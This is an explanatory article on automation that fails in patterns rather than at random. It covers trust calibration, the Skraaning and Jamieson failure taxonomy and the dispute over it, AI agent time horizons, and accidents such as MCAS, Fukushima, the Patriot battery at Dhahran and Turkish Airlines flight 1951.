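# Human-automation teams when automation fails in patterns rather than at random

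## What makes an automation failure systematic rather than random?

*Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* defines a human-automation team as at least one person and at least one automated system that work on the same task and depend on each other's output. Automation is any machine function that senses, analyses, advises, decides or acts in place of a person, whether its rules come from a programmer or from data. The person, called the operator, may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a driver, a clinician or an analyst. Automation in use is rarely right every time, so the operator has to decide when to go along with it, which is easier if its errors follow a pattern.

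In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed data from a simple laboratory version of this arrangement, in which 240 students played a maritime surveillance operator. The display highlights one vessel, and the student applies a set of rules to assign it to one of six classes, such as cargo vessel. An automated aid then recommends a class, which the student accepts or rejects. Afterwards the screen shows the correct answer beside the student's answer and the aid's.

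When the aid recommends the wrong class, the automation has failed even though no part of it has broken. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a study of railway signallers, distinguishes reliability, which means that a system does not break down, from competence, which means that it consistently makes correct decisions. Most of what follows concerns competence.

A failure is systematic if it results from an identifiable condition and recurs when that condition does. For example, an aid for identifying vessels fails systematically if it mistakes tankers for cargo ships whenever fog blurs the camera image. A failure is random if no available feature of the situation helps to predict it. If the aid instead misidentifies one vessel in ten regardless of weather or vessel type, its failures are random as far as the operator can tell.

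### The engineering definition

Safety engineers use "systematic" and "random" in a somewhat different sense. Their standard for functional safety, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the commission's online vocabulary, reproduces the standard's definition of the term as a "failure, related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operational procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor can eliminate. In a random hardware failure, by contrast, a component degrades and fails at an unpredictable time. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers,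 Ladkin (2018) points out that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", which is not what statisticians mean by the word.

Repair is a good way to tell systematic failures from random ones. Replacing a burnt-out relay with an identical new one removes the fault, but replacing a computer that runs a faulty program with an identical computer running the same program does not. According to the notes Ladkin quotes from the standard, corrective maintenance without modification will usually leave the cause of a systematic failure in place, and engineers can trigger such a failure by simulating its cause.

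The commission has a second definition, by a different committee, which Ladkin considers inconsistent with the first. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015) defines the term as a failure that occurs consistently under particular conditions of handling, storage or use. This definition is closer to an operator's concerns because it is based on the conditions of the failure rather than the remedy.

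In the engineering sense used in IEC 61508, random failures are the predictable ones. When equipment has many components that wear out at various rates, engineers can estimate with reasonable accuracy how often it will fail, though not when. They can't easily do this for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. An operator, however, has little use for the number of errors an aid will make this year and needs to know whether the recommendation on the screen is one of them. Only a systematic failure gives the operator a basis for judging that.

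Engineers and operators will also classify some failures differently. IEC 61508 has only two categories, random hardware failures and systematic failures, so it classifies every software failure as systematic, even those no operator could predict. A sensor that burns out at an unpredictable moment is a random hardware failure. But if a warning light comes on when the sensor is dead, and the automation makes the same error whenever the light is on, those errors are systematic for the operator. The operator's sense is the useful one for studying human-automation teams.

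The technical report ISO/TR 12489 warns against confusing "systematic" with "systemic", and the IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, reprints the warning. In that report, systemic failures depend on the system around a component. For example, a valve's failure to close is dangerous only if the valve belongs to a safety system that closes it on demand. The Lexicon nevertheless puts the IEC definition of a systematic failure under the heading "Systemic Failure".

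### Random to whom?

Software shows most clearly how a failure can have a definite cause and still look random. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances return, but nobody knows for certain which inputs will arrive from outside, or when one will trigger the fault. The failures therefore form a random process for anyone who watches them. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a discussion on the same mailing list, contains this argument. It is the standard reply to engineers who conclude that a program's reliability can't meaningfully be called a probability because its failures are repeatable.

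Whether an aid's failures are random in this sense depends on what the observer knows. Two people might watch the same aid make the same errors, one beside a window and the other in a windowless control room. The person at the window notices that the errors happen in fog, while the person in the control room sees only occasional errors with no pattern. A visibility gauge in the control room would make the failures systematic for that person too, without any change to the aid.

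Random hardware failures can also follow a pattern. Lundteigen and Rausand note in their teaching slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, that the rate of these failures may be constant during a component's useful life but varies during burn-in at the start and wear-out at the end. A technician who knows a part's age can therefore predict its failure somewhat better than an operator who does not.

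With complete knowledge of a deterministic system, no randomness would remain. Computer scientists describe that limit with the term error boundary, the line between the inputs that a system handles correctly and those that it gets wrong. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) quotes a formal definition from Bansal and colleagues, in which the boundary is a function

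f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

For an input x and the system's output h(x), f is T if the output is the correct action and F if it is not. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) describe the operator's mental model as m : x → {T, F}, which marks the inputs that the person trusts the system to get right. A perfect operator's m would agree with f on every input. Real operators see a limited number of cases and have limited memory and attention, so they can realistically hope to learn only a few conditions, such as fog, that separate the system's better work from its worse.

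### Overall and conditional reliability

Overall reliability is the share of all cases in which the automation is right. Conditional reliability is the share of cases in which it is right under a stated condition. If the conditions do not overlap and together cover every case, the overall figure is the average of the conditional ones, each weighted by how often its condition occurs:

R = Σ p(c) × R(c)

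where p(c) is the share of cases in which condition c holds and R(c) is the reliability in those cases.

A hypothetical camera-based vessel aid is right 97.5% of the time in clear weather, which accounts for 80% of its cases, and 60% of the time in fog, which accounts for the other 20%. Its overall reliability is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90, or 90%.

| Condition | Cases per 1,000 | Right | Wrong | Reliability |
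|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 800 | 780 | 20 | 97.5% |
| Fog | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

This aid is 90% reliable overall, but it is less reliable than that in fog and more reliable in clear weather. Fog accounts for a fifth of the cases and four-fifths of the errors, so a recommendation in fog is sixteen times as likely to be wrong as one in clear weather. An operator who knows this can reserve most of their suspicion for foggy days, though how much the team gains depends on how well the operator classifies vessels in fog without the aid.

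The aid's overall accuracy also depends on the climate as much as on the aid itself. A second message in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* makes the general point that a program's reliability depends crucially on the distribution of its inputs, not only on their range. The same aid would be right about 95.6% of the time in a harbour with fog in only 5% of cases, and about 78.8% of the time in a harbour with fog in half of all cases. An operator who moved from the first harbour to the second would think the aid had become worse, and so would anyone who judged it by its total errors.

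Fog only partly predicts the aid's errors. The aid is still right about 120 of the 200 foggy vessels, and its 80 errors are random to an operator who knows only that there is fog. Another condition, such as the distance to the vessel, might separate the errors from the correct answers. Until someone finds such a condition, the aid's failures are partly systematic and partly random, and a rule such as "never trust it in fog" will make the operator reject some good advice.

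### Systematic does not mean learnable

An operator may work for years with automation that fails in a strict pattern and never discover the pattern. To learn it from experience, the operator must encounter the failure condition repeatedly, be able to see it before acting, and get feedback showing that the automation was wrong.

Some conditions that cause systematic failures do not recur. Suppose two ships transmit the same identification number by mistake, and the aid swaps their classes. Engineers correct the flaw overnight. The failure was systematic by any of the definitions above, since it had a definite cause and anyone could reproduce it by running the old software on the same data. But the operator met it once and will not meet it again. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, expect the risk to be greatest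 in roughly this type of situation, where several factors (two interacting faults, say) combine in a way that nobody anticipated. Experience does little to prepare operators for such combinations, because an operator may never see the same one twice.

In other cases the condition recurs but operators cannot see it. In one of the experiments that Strickland and colleagues analysed, the aid's reliability alternated between 95% and 55%, switching every 40 vessels. Participants received feedback after every decision but no warning of the switches, so they could infer a bad stretch only after encountering some of its errors. A flight deck can have the same defect. Feary and Roth describe a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam in 2009, in which one autothrottle message stood for two behaviours, the one the crew would have expected and the one actually in force.

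Missing feedback is harder to notice than a recurring condition such as fog. Suppose an aid sorts vessels into those a patrol boat should inspect and those it may ignore, and in fog it often tells the patrol to ignore smugglers. Everyone can see the fog, but the patrol never visits the ignored vessels, so the missed smugglers do not come to light. The operator hears only about honest crews the patrol inspected needlessly, and may well decide that the aid is too cautious. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) describes error management as a process of detecting, understanding and correcting errors, which this operator cannot begin without learning of the misses.

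### Trust that varies with the situation

Knowing a failure pattern helps only if it changes when the operator relies on the automation. Reliance means acting on the automation's output, or leaving a task to it, without doing the task oneself. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on the subject, distinguishes reliance from trust, which it defines as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an aid and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

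Reliance on automation can be partial, though much of the literature treats it as all or nothing. Lee and See also treat it this way, but they call it a simplification. Balfe and colleagues, for example, observed rail signallers working with Automatic Route Setting, a system that sets the routes of trains according to the timetable. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so the signallers use their experience to judge when to step in. They seldom turn it off altogether. Far more often, they disable it over one section of track or set a route themselves before it can.

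Whether this selective reliance is sensible depends on how well the operator's trust fits the automation. The best-known measure of fit is calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's actual capabilities. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds those capabilities, leads people to rely on the automation when they should not, while distrust, or trust that falls short of them, leads people to reject help they could use. Calibration is a nearly complete measure of fit for an aid whose reliability never changes, but it can mislead for the fog aid, whose reliability varies with the weather. An operator who puts the aid's reliability at 90% in all weather matches the overall figure exactly but overtrusts the aid in fog and slightly distrusts it on clear days.

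Two further concepts from Lee and See help describe the mistake. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. The fog aid's reliability drops by 37.5 percentage points between clear weather and fog, so an operator whose estimate drops only from 92% to 88% has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or moment of the automation's work. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the aid on cargo ships and doubt it on fishing boats. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the automation's capability from moment to moment, and Lee and See include the adjustments people should make when a change of context affects that capability. An operator with high temporal specificity becomes wary when fog arrives, before the first bad recommendation, and relaxes when it lifts. One with low temporal specificity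 responds only to long-term changes and might lose trust in the aid after a foggy month, when the weather is clearing and the aid is becoming more reliable.

Balfe and colleagues found some evidence that experienced operators consider more than the automation's average reliability. Laboratory studies had consistently found the automation's reliability and competence to be the most important aspects of trust. The researchers observed signallers for 90 minutes in four signalling centres and questioned them about their trust, and found that understanding of the automation was its strongest dimension. This fits a workplace where the automation is competent in some circumstances but not others, and where operators have had years to learn which are which, though the study does not establish that understanding improved their interventions.

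## Why does deployed automation fail in patterns?

Designers have to decide how automation will behave before people use it. They do this by imagining scenarios, according to van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, but they cannot imagine them all. If the automation handles a situation they missed badly, it will usually do so again when that situation recurs, so its failures follow a pattern.

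How much designers leave out depends on where the automation works. A lift is a fairly closed system. Nothing else moves in its shaft and its doors open only at a fixed number of floors, so its designers can list nearly everything that might happen. Street traffic is an open system. A car may meet a fallen tree, a flock of sheep or a police officer who waves it through a red light, and designers can never list every such event. Van Paassen and colleagues consider closed systems good candidates for reliable automation, but they think fully automating driving is extremely difficult.

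### Automation that follows written rules

Rule-based automation converts physical quantities into signals and runs a set program when the signals meet every condition on a list. A person doing the same job can also ask whether the program still serves its purpose. Van Paassen and colleagues found no sign of such reasoning in the automation of the time, even in descriptions of advanced self-driving cars. Without it, a wrong signal or an unsuitable rule leads to a wrong action.

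The simplest failures occur outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions designers built a system for, such as road type, speed and weather. For example, a car may keep to its lane by finding the painted lines in a camera image and steering towards the middle. When snow covers the lines, the software may hand the steering back to the driver, or it may pick out some other edge, such as a rut in the snow, and steer by that. The same failure can happen on every snowy road, even though no part of the car has broken.

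Correct logic also produces wrong actions when a sensor gives it a wrong value. MCAS, a function Boeing added to the 737 MAX, was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. According to Van Paassen and colleagues, the original version activated when the measured angle exceeded a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. MCAS then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as the conditions held.

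In the two MCAS crashes, the sensor indicated a steep angle from the start of the flight. MCAS did not respond until the flaps were in and the autopilot was off, because it was programmed to act only when all three conditions held. The failure had a strict pattern, but the crews could hardly have seen it, since their instruments did not show the angle. Someone watching the signal would probably have realised that the sensor was wrong, because an aircraft that is climbing and accelerating normally is not stalling. Boeing's later version makes a crude form of that check by requiring the aircraft's two sensors to agree to within 5.5 degrees. It also does not activate twice in the same episode.

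A single bad sensor can also cause several failures at once. The faulty sensor on the captain's side fed the altitude and speed displays as well as MCAS, so the captain's altitude reading was more than 200 feet too low and the speed reading 13 knots too low. It also set off a stall warning and a low-speed warning, so the pilots were already diagnosing several problems when MCAS began to push the nose down. Pilots generally do not know which functions share a sensor, so a fault like this looks to them like many unrelated ones. Van Paassen and colleagues say that working out the cause is more like debugging a program than finding the right page in a manual.

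Sometimes the data are correct and the rule works as written, but the result is still bad because nobody foresaw the case. Boeing had installed a device on the 737 MAX that opens the cockpit door if the cabin loses pressure. When a panel came off one of the planes in flight in January 2024, the cockpit door opened as designed, but it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

A similar failure had far worse consequences at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. Reactor Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools a reactor by condensing its steam and returning the water. Valves in the condenser's pipes could shut it off from the reactor, which is the safe response if a pipe breaks. The tsunami flooded the power supplies, and the loss of battery power made the valves close even though no pipe had broken. The Science Council of Japan (SCJ, 2017) estimates that the valves closed almost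 completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. In *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, Narabayashi calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in that situation and argues that the accident would soon have ended if the condenser had kept running.

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) calls automation "literal-minded" when it cannot detect whether its model of the world matches its actual situation. The valves at Fukushima are an example. Closing them would have been right in the situation the designers wrote the rule for, but in the actual situation it removed the reactor's cooling.

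Hidden modes can make automation look erratic even when it is regular. Suppose a pilot dials 3.3 into an autopilot to begin a descent. In one mode the number means an angle of 3.3 degrees, and in another it means a rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, the angle gives a descent of about 800 feet per minute, so a pilot who intends the angle while the autopilot is in the rate mode will descend about four times as fast as intended. Van Paassen and colleagues attribute mode confusion to autopilots' many modes and to the complex conditions under which they switch between them, often without any action by the pilot.

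Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose ice builds up faster on one wing than on the other. The aircraft starts to roll, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold it level, and the pilots notice nothing. As the ice grows, the autopilot needs ever larger corrections, until it reaches its limit and disconnects. The pilots then take over an aircraft that begins to roll at once. They could have detected the problem earlier by watching the size of the corrections, but a crew has little reason to do so while the flight is steady.

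### Automation that learns from data

A learned model's rules come from examples, so its designers do not choose which conditions produce each answer and often cannot state them. Its failures still follow patterns, many of which come from the training data.

One common cause is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Suppose engineers train the vessel aid on photographs, and most of the tanker photographs come from one oil terminal with red cranes. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, and relying on the cranes may reduce them as effectively as relying on the shape of the hull. If the engineers test the aid on other photographs from the same terminal, which also show the cranes, it will do well. In service, it will tend to label any ship in front of red cranes a tanker and to miss tankers on the open sea. An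 operator might notice that the errors cluster at one berth but not know why.

Other failures affect groups or conditions that were rare in the training data. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so rare examples have little influence on the result. If 50 of 10,000 photographs show dredgers, a model that gets every dredger wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. Similarly, a diagnostic model trained mostly on adults could be poor at diagnosing children and still have excellent overall accuracy. The gap is visible only if someone calculates accuracy for each group separately.

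A model may also become less reliable because the cases it handles in use differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift. In the mildest form, only the mix of familiar conditions changes, as when the vessel aid moves to a foggier harbour. An operator who knows its record in fog can still predict its performance there. That record is much less useful if the new harbour has sea ice, which never appeared in the training photographs. The correct answers can also change, even if the images do not. If the coastguard decides to count large fishing boats as factory ships, the aid will misclassify them until engineers retrain it.

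Cars now combine learned models with rules. Van Paassen and colleagues note that designers increasingly use machine learning to interpret sensor data, and that the basic fault in "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, often lies in the sensors or in the learned model that interprets the camera images. The driver is supposed to step in when the automation goes wrong but has no quick way to override the brakes. If the shadow of a bridge triggered the braking, for example, the failure would be systematic. A driver whose car had braked hard only twice in a year, under two different bridges, would probably still think it random.

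### AI agents and the length of the task

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and testing a program. For them, one useful predictor of failure is the length of the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take over a set of tasks and has an agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time as the predictor. The curve can be written as

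p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a skilled person time t. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For a hypothetical agent with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the curve gives the following values:

| Time a skilled person needs | Probability that the agent succeeds |
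|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This is another example of conditional reliability, but the condition is task length instead of fog. Anyone who treats an agent with a four-hour horizon as 50% reliable on every task will check its short tasks too much and its long ones too little.

The curve doesn't explain why agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks. Longer tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong, but a constant risk of failure per hour would produce a different curve. With the same four-hour horizon, success would be 84% at one hour and about 6% at sixteen. Agents can also check their work and try again, which MCAS could not do, so an early mistake doesn't necessarily ruin a long task.

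To use such a curve, an operator has to estimate how long the task would take a person, which is hard for unfamiliar work. Even with that estimate, the operator can't tell which one-hour tasks make up the 20% that fail. METR's tasks come largely from software work and have results that a computer can score, so a horizon measured on them may not hold for work with vague goals or several people involved. The method also works poorly for very capable agents, because an agent that completes nearly every task in the set leaves too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half.

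### Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy

Skraaning and Jamieson, who study the crews of nuclear plants in full-scale simulators, drew up a taxonomy of the ways in which automation fails. They wanted experimenters to look beyond the sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function. Their taxonomy has three categories of failure that automation induces, plus a separate category for human and organisational slips. Van Paassen and colleagues proposed a complementary scheme with four classes: basic, design-induced, coordination and systemic failures. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows:

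| Skraaning and Jamieson's category | What goes wrong | Examples | Nearest class in the other scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | An isolated part or function of the automation | Loss of power, broken hardware, a programming error | Basic |
| Systemic automation failure | The connections among equipment, logic and functions | A faulty sensor, use outside the design basis, automatic functions that work against each other | Design-induced or systemic; basic for a faulty sensor |
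| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The fit between the automation's design and its operators | Hidden modes, failures that operators cannot recognise | Coordination or systemic |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People's actions or an organisation's arrangements | Accidental deactivation, inadequate training | None |

Many systemic failures are also systematic, since they recur with the same faulty sensor or the same weather. Some elementary failures are systematic too, such as a programming error that a certain input always triggers.

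Van Paassen and colleagues describe Skraaning and Jamieson's categories as based on the visible symptoms of design problems, and their own as based on the mechanisms by which people and automation interact. Skraaning and Jamieson also consider their categories to be about mechanisms, and say they did not group failures by effect on the operator.

The clearest practical difference is in how the two groups classify a dead sensor. Van Paassen and colleagues call it a basic failure because operators care whether the automation does its job, regardless of which part failed. Skraaning and Jamieson call it systemic because the automation itself still works and only its input is bad. Van Paassen and colleagues reserve "systemic" largely for cases where several automatic functions interfere with each other or compete for the operator's attention, as the alarms did in the MCAS accidents.

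Emilie Roth, a specialist in the design of human-machine systems, added two mechanisms from Fukushima, where similar reactors had different outcomes after the same disaster. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two events happens first. For example, a motor-driven valve stops where it is when its motor loses power, so its final position may depend on whether the control circuit or the motor fails first. A corner condition is an unusual combination of circumstances, each of which the system might have handled alone. Roth also named a broader class, failures that designers did not foresee. Three other commentaries raised the same point, and Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that their taxonomy should have included this class from the start.

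Skraaning and Jamieson published a revised taxonomy in 2024 in reply to fifteen commentaries. It kept the main categories but adopted many of the commentaries' suggestions. Loss of power, for example, now includes hydraulic and pneumatic power as well as electricity. They warned that each addition made the descriptions more complicated, and that a taxonomy with too much detail would be hard to use in experiments.

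### The dispute over the taxonomy

Several critics disliked the separate category for human slips. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that many such slips begin with the machine. Drivers may overestimate a car because its maker calls a feature "Autopilot", and pilots may misunderstand an aircraft because their training does not match its automation. She would study how the whole system of people and machines responds to a failure, rather than one operator and one automatic function in isolation.

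Skraaning and Jamieson share this view in principle but doubt that experimenters can use it. If every bad outcome involving automation counted as an automation failure, readers could no longer tell from the term what an experiment had tested. This is a good reason to keep the categories narrow, but a slip caused by a misleading name may still belong on the list of failures that automation induces.

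Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, is concerned with how labels direct blame after an accident. The label "automation failure" directs investigators to the technology, while "human performance challenges" directs them to the operator and the operator's training. Neither directs them to the company that skipped a test or the regulator that allowed it. Chiou would replace the taxonomy's mutually exclusive categories with labels that can overlap. If operators do not understand a system because they were poorly trained, the case could count as both an organisational slip and an interaction breakdown, since a better interface might have needed less training. The people responsible for each would then have to solve the problem together. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had never meant to apportion blame, but they reworded parts of the taxonomy to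 make misuse less likely.

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, objected that the taxonomy confuses causes with effects. Accidental deactivation, for example, appears as a human slip although a badly designed switch may have caused it. She also thought the taxonomy blamed operators. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that a taxonomy sorts things and need not explain how one leads to another. They also pointed out that they had named poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload in their list of slips.

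Endsley's most serious criticism was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different categories of failure. If they do not, an experimenter gains little by staging one kind instead of another. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded the point and said they were running simulator experiments to find out.

Cooke describes an experiment that suggests the kind of failure can matter, although it did not test these categories. Teams controlled a simulated drone that took reconnaissance photographs. In some cases a display stopped giving location information, and team members worked around the gap by telling each other what they knew. In others a supposedly autonomous teammate, played by a member of the research staff, failed to understand requests. The teams then repeated the request until it worked or went on without the photograph. Some participants assumed they were at fault,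 because they were new to the task and expected the AI to know better.

Barrett Caldwell, a systems engineer, thought the debate was at the wrong level, because automation is only one part of a larger system with its own purpose. He recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate each by its probability, its severity and how likely someone is to detect it. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that their taxonomy was the wrong tool for designing whole systems, but said it could supply entries for such an analysis. They added that the method usually considers one failure at a time and covers only failures the analysts already know about. These limits are serious in cases like Fukushima, where several failures combined in a way nobody had planned for. Caldwell's interest in detection is still useful for the operator's problem, because neither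 taxonomy sorts failures by whether anyone could foresee them.

### Which patterns an operator could see

Elementary failures rarely give the operator a pattern to learn in advance. A circuit usually burns out without a visible cue, although the operator can predict its behaviour afterwards because it stays dead until someone replaces it. A programming error is easier to anticipate if the operator can see its trigger, such as crossing the International Date Line, but the operator cannot anticipate an error triggered by a particular sequence of values in memory.

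Systemic failures follow patterns that range from easy to hard for an operator to see. Weather outside the conditions the automation was designed for recurs, and the operator can often see it before deciding whether to rely on the automation. An operator can spot a bad sensor only if there is another instrument to compare it with. If the automation conceals a fault by correcting for it, the operator can see a sign of the fault if a display shows how much the automation is correcting. Operators have usually never experienced the combinations of circumstances that nobody foresaw, and a race condition may produce a different result even when the same disturbance returns.

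Interaction breakdowns often follow strict patterns that the display hides. A mode changes under fixed conditions, so an operator who could see both the mode and the conditions could predict the result. Skraaning and Jamieson note that hidden modes are typically deliberate, if inadvisable, design features, whereas errors in the automation's logic are unintentional. Designers can therefore show operators the modes, but they cannot warn operators about logic errors that no designer has found.

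Slips have patterns too, but the cues are in the people and their working conditions. Accidental deactivations might be most common at the end of a night shift or among staff new to a control panel. A tired operator would struggle to notice this pattern, but a manager with a year of incident reports could find it fairly easily.

Some failure patterns in learned models are easier for operators to see than others. An operator can recognise a dredger or a child and, with feedback on enough cases, learn that the model does badly on them. A shortcut is harder to recognise because the operator looks at the ship while the model's answer depends on the cranes. Distribution shift causes the most trouble for experienced operators, since a new camera or a retrained model can invalidate a pattern they took months to learn. They may then keep trusting the aid in conditions where it used to be reliable.

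## What do accidents show about who knew the pattern?

Accident investigators can read maintenance logs, flight recorders and internal messages that operators never see, so their reports often show who knew about a failure before it caused harm. In the four cases below, the automation had failed in much the same way before the accident, and someone had noticed or recorded it. The operators had received general warnings at most, and in at least one case nothing.

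### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, a radar-guided system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, was protecting the air base there but did not fire at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

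A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts the object's next position from its velocity and the time of the detection. The radar then processes only a limited area around that position, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system does not track the missile, and the battery does not fire.

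The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds before using it. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The conversion therefore lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the count. It came to about one part in a million of the running time, which gives

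shift of the range gate ≈ v × 0.00000095 × T

where v is the target's speed and T is the time since the computer last started. GAO's figures correspond to a speed of about 2,000 metres per second:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
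| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

In the Gulf, targets flew faster and batteries ran longer than the Patriot's designers had planned for. They built it to move often, running for only a few hours in one place, and to shoot at targets flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. After three hours, the gate for a target at that speed would be off by only about 7 metres. A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, and the batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel generally stayed in fixed positions.

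Israeli forces found the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had decided against recorders, fearing the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly. On 11 February, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours of running. The shift grows in proportion to running time, and the system fails to track a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, so the data implied a limit of 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work out a limit. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed other users were not running their systems for eight hours at a time.

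The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they told users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming, but they did not specify how long a "very long" run time was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Any crew can record how long its computer has been on, and restarting the system took only 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But a restart left the battery blind for that time during a war, and a crew could not weigh that risk against the risk of leaving the system on unless it knew how long the system could safely run. It might reasonably have taken "very long" to mean weeks.

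### Turkish Airlines flight 1951, 2009

The Boeing 737-800 that Feary and Roth used as an example of an ambiguous autothrottle message crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes the investigation.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the height from the left altimeter unless that altimeter marked its reading as faulty. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of -8 feet and marked it as usable. The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which is supposed to reduce the engines to idle for touchdown when the aircraft is below 27 feet with its flaps set for landing. Because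 of the false reading, it did this at about 2,000 feet. Meanwhile, the right autopilot, which had the correct height from the right altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path, and the aircraft slowed down.

The idling engines looked normal at first because air traffic control had lined the aircraft up to meet the glide path from above, so it had to lose both speed and height. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet. The stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. By the time the crew applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had stalled too low to recover.

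The investigators never found out why the altimeter gave a height of -8 feet. No pilot could have predicted when the false reading would occur, but the autothrottle's response to it followed from its design. A pilot who knew that the autothrottle used this altimeter's readings could have treated a negative height in flight as a reason to take over the throttles.

The crew had several signs of the fault. Landing gear warnings sounded at unusual heights, the captain's display showed -8 feet, and the captain said "radio altimeter". But the manuals and training didn't cover the autothrottle's dependence on the left altimeter. Boeing's documentation for pilots paired the right autopilot with the right altimeter, so the crew had some reason to think a fault on the left would not matter. The Board concluded that they could not have been expected to work out what the warnings meant. It also found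 that they failed to monitor the airspeed, which they could have done without understanding the fault.

The same aircraft had done this on both previous days. On 23 February, as it approached London Heathrow, the autothrottle went into retard flare below 500 feet, and the crew switched it off after four seconds. On 24 February, near Damascus, the mode stayed on for 94 seconds and the speed fell 16 knots below the selected value. The crew disconnected the autothrottle, but it went back into the same mode ten seconds after they switched it on again. Neither crew recorded the fault in the aircraft's log. They told investigators that it could not be reproduced on the ground or had not recurred on the return flight.

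The aircraft's data recorder held 148 false heights from the previous ten months and 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few of them. Some were too large to appear on the cockpit display. Turkish Airlines had been raising the altimeter problem with Boeing since 2001, but treated it as a maintenance problem. Its engineers replaced antennas and fitted gaskets to keep out moisture, but nobody told the pilots about it.

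Boeing knew what a false height could do to the autothrottle. In 2004 its Safety Review Board discussed two flights on which retard flare had come on at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded there was no safety problem, because the fault was unlikely below 500 feet and pilots would have enough warning to intervene. In the same year, Boeing added an instruction to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, telling them not to use the associated autothrottle for the approach if a radio altimeter is not working. The crew of flight 1951 had no reason to open the guide, since the altimeter had shown no fault before take-off.

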